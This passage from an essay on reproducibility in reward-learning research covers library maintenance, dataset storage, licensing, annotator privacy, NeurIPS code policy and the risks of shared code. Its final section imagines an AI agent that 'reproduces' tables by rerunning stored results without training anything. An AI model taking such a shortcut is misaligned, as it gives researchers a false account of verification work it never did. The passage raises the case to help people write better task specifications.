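| APReL | NumPy | Under a month | 0 | None |
| Intel Coach | TensorFlow 1 or MXNet | A month | 7 | Over 58% |
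| Stable Baselines2 | TensorFlow 1 | Over 3 months | 1 | 89% |
| OpenAI Baselines | TensorFlow 1 | Over 2.5 years | 0 | 49% |
| Original GAIL code | Theano | Over 4 years | 0 | None |
| Original AIRL code | TensorFlow 1 | Over 4 years | 0 | None |

To check the papers that introduced GAIL and AIRL, a reader most needs the original programs. Both had gone more than four years without a change, had no tests or documentation, and depended on frameworks that most researchers had stopped using. These details come from a comparison that Gleave and colleagues made to show the advantages of their own library, but the dates and frameworks are easy to verify.

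The table doesn't show how many of these programs still ran. A finished program can work unchanged for years if someone preserves the software it depends on, while one under active development can break every month. Finding out how many still run would require installing each program from its own instructions and running a fixed test.

Some parts of a release stay usable longer than others. Scores saved as plain text should stay readable for decades. Trained models need a version of PyTorch that can open them, and retraining also needs compatible versions of the environments and of Stable-Baselines3. MAVRL's scripts for the full search assume a cluster that runs the scheduling program SLURM. Saving every score along with the code is therefore worth the small effort, because the scores will probably still be readable after the code that produced them stops running.

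### Storage, licences and privacy

Trained reward models for control tasks take up little space. A network with six layers of 256 units, like those of Metz and colleagues, holds roughly 350,000 numbers, or about 1.5 megabytes, so the 300 models for their noise-free experiments would need around 450 megabytes. The feedback datasets can be larger. Each step of the standard humanoid task has 365 numbers for its state and action, so one dataset of 10,000 segments could take up 730 megabytes, and the study used five datasets per environment. Ordinary hosting services can handle this much data. NeurIPS limits the file that authors upload for review to 100 megabytes, but they can link to larger datasets.

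Licensing costs little money but needs attention. People can read public code that has no licence, but they generally have no right to reuse it. In its checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to name the version and licence of everything they build on and to state the terms for anything new. A study of several feedback types might combine a simulator, a reinforcement-learning library, a reward-learning library and someone else's recordings, each with its own terms.

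Unlike simulated annotators, people have privacy to protect. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) tells researchers to limit the exposure of personally identifiable information unless people have given informed consent. Researchers who create a dataset from real people should also ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not.

These rules affect what a useful release can contain. RLHF-Blender stores the time and the user's identity with each response. Removing the identity would protect annotators but prevent other researchers from checking whether one person answered consistently or whether people's preferences differed. Replacing each name with a random code would still allow these checks, but in a study with five volunteers, colleagues might work out who gave which answers. Researchers should therefore settle the terms of release before they collect feedback, because asking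 for consent afterwards may mean tracing people who have moved on.

### What NeurIPS requires

NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not require it. Reviewers cannot reject a paper just because it has no code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. A paper about a reward-learning library would therefore need to include the library, while a paper about a new loss for ratings could describe the loss fully in writing. Every submission must provide a reasonable way to reproduce or verify its results.

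Authors must also complete a checklist, and the conference rejects papers without one before review. The checklist covers settings, error bars, computing resources, licences and human participants, among other things. Authors may answer "No" if they justify it. One question is whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example in failed trials. The answers could differ greatly even between papers with equally modest final experiments.

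Submitting code does not mean that anyone runs it. NeurIPS tells reviewers that they don't have to read supplementary material, which includes code. It also accepts code that cannot run elsewhere if the authors explain why, such as needing a particular robot or a commercial simulator. The policy makes checking possible but leaves it to volunteers, and researchers have received little credit for checking other people's work.

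NeurIPS has tried to change that incentive. In 2026 it gave official track status to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began as a small community experiment in 2018. In the announcement, *MLRC 2026* (2026), the organisers acknowledge that the field's emphasis on novelty gives reproducibility studies little reward. They value a careful failure to reproduce a result as highly as a confirmation.

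NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) covers work published at leading conferences and journals since 2025. That includes the 2025 study of six feedback types and the MAVRL paper, which appeared at two other conferences. Even in this track, the conference recommends sharing code but doesn't require it. It asks authors to deposit their programs in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives source code a permanent identifier. The archive keeps code available if its repository is deleted, but it doesn't prevent the code's dependencies from becoming outdated.

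### Does shared code spread shared mistakes?

One objection to shared code is that a single bug can affect every paper that uses it. Suppose ten teams each write their own program, each with a 10% chance of a serious bug. On average, one paper is wrong, and its results may stand out from the other nine. If all ten teams use one program with the same 10% chance, the average is still one wrong paper, but there is a 90% chance that every paper is sound and a 10% chance that all ten are wrong, with results that agree.

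Gleave and colleagues warn that a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is, and the imitation library provides an example. AIRL failed on the ant in their 2022 benchmark but succeeded in the library's later one. A researcher who used the 2022 setup as a baseline on the ant could have beaten it with almost any method that learned to walk.

However, readers could find this weakness because the benchmark was public. If one team had written its own version of AIRL and reported only a low score, nobody else could have told whether the algorithm or the program was at fault. Shared code also gives more people a reason to look for bugs, so the chance that it contains a serious one should be lower than the 10% in the example. Once a bug is fixed, every user who updates gets the fix.

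Shared code can also narrow research by making some experiments much easier than others. Four of the older programs in the 2022 comparison, including the original GAIL and AIRL code, worked with only one reinforcement-learning algorithm, TRPO. Anyone who wanted to test another had to rewrite much of the program. The imitation library accepts any of seven algorithms from Stable-Baselines3, so this restriction came from the older programs' design, not from sharing code. The influence of default settings is harder to avoid, because users often keep them even when they could change them.

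The risk of correlated errors is a good reason to keep at least one independent implementation of any method that many papers depend on. Researchers can then check the two implementations against each other through differential testing. If every team writes everything from scratch, there are plenty of independent implementations, but nobody has time to investigate the differences between them.

### When an AI agent does the checking

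AI agents that can install software, run experiments and fix errors reduce the human effort that makes reproduction unattractive. The new NeurIPS track covers automated methods for replicating papers and studies that evaluate those methods. For a small study like MAVRL's grid-world experiments, an agent could retrain every winning model and report the differences within hours.

Whoever assigns the task has to say what counts as success. An agent asked to "reproduce the tables" could run MAVRL's script and return perfect matches in a minute without training anything. A better request would specify the kind of check, rule out stored scores and require the complete logs.

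Replication needs stricter rules, because an agent that reads the released code before writing its own version is likely to copy the choices made in that code, including any mistakes. The researcher can get more independent evidence by giving the agent only the paper and withholding the code until the new program is finished. The agent's model may still have seen the public code during training, so the two programs may never be fully independent.

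If coding agents become good at rebuilding methods from papers, released code will save less labour, but people will still need it to check what the original team did. A coding agent that rebuilt the 2025 study from its text would have to decide whether the PPO agents received standardised rewards. It could try both, but if the two versions ranked the feedback types differently, only the original code or saved settings could show which version the paper reported.
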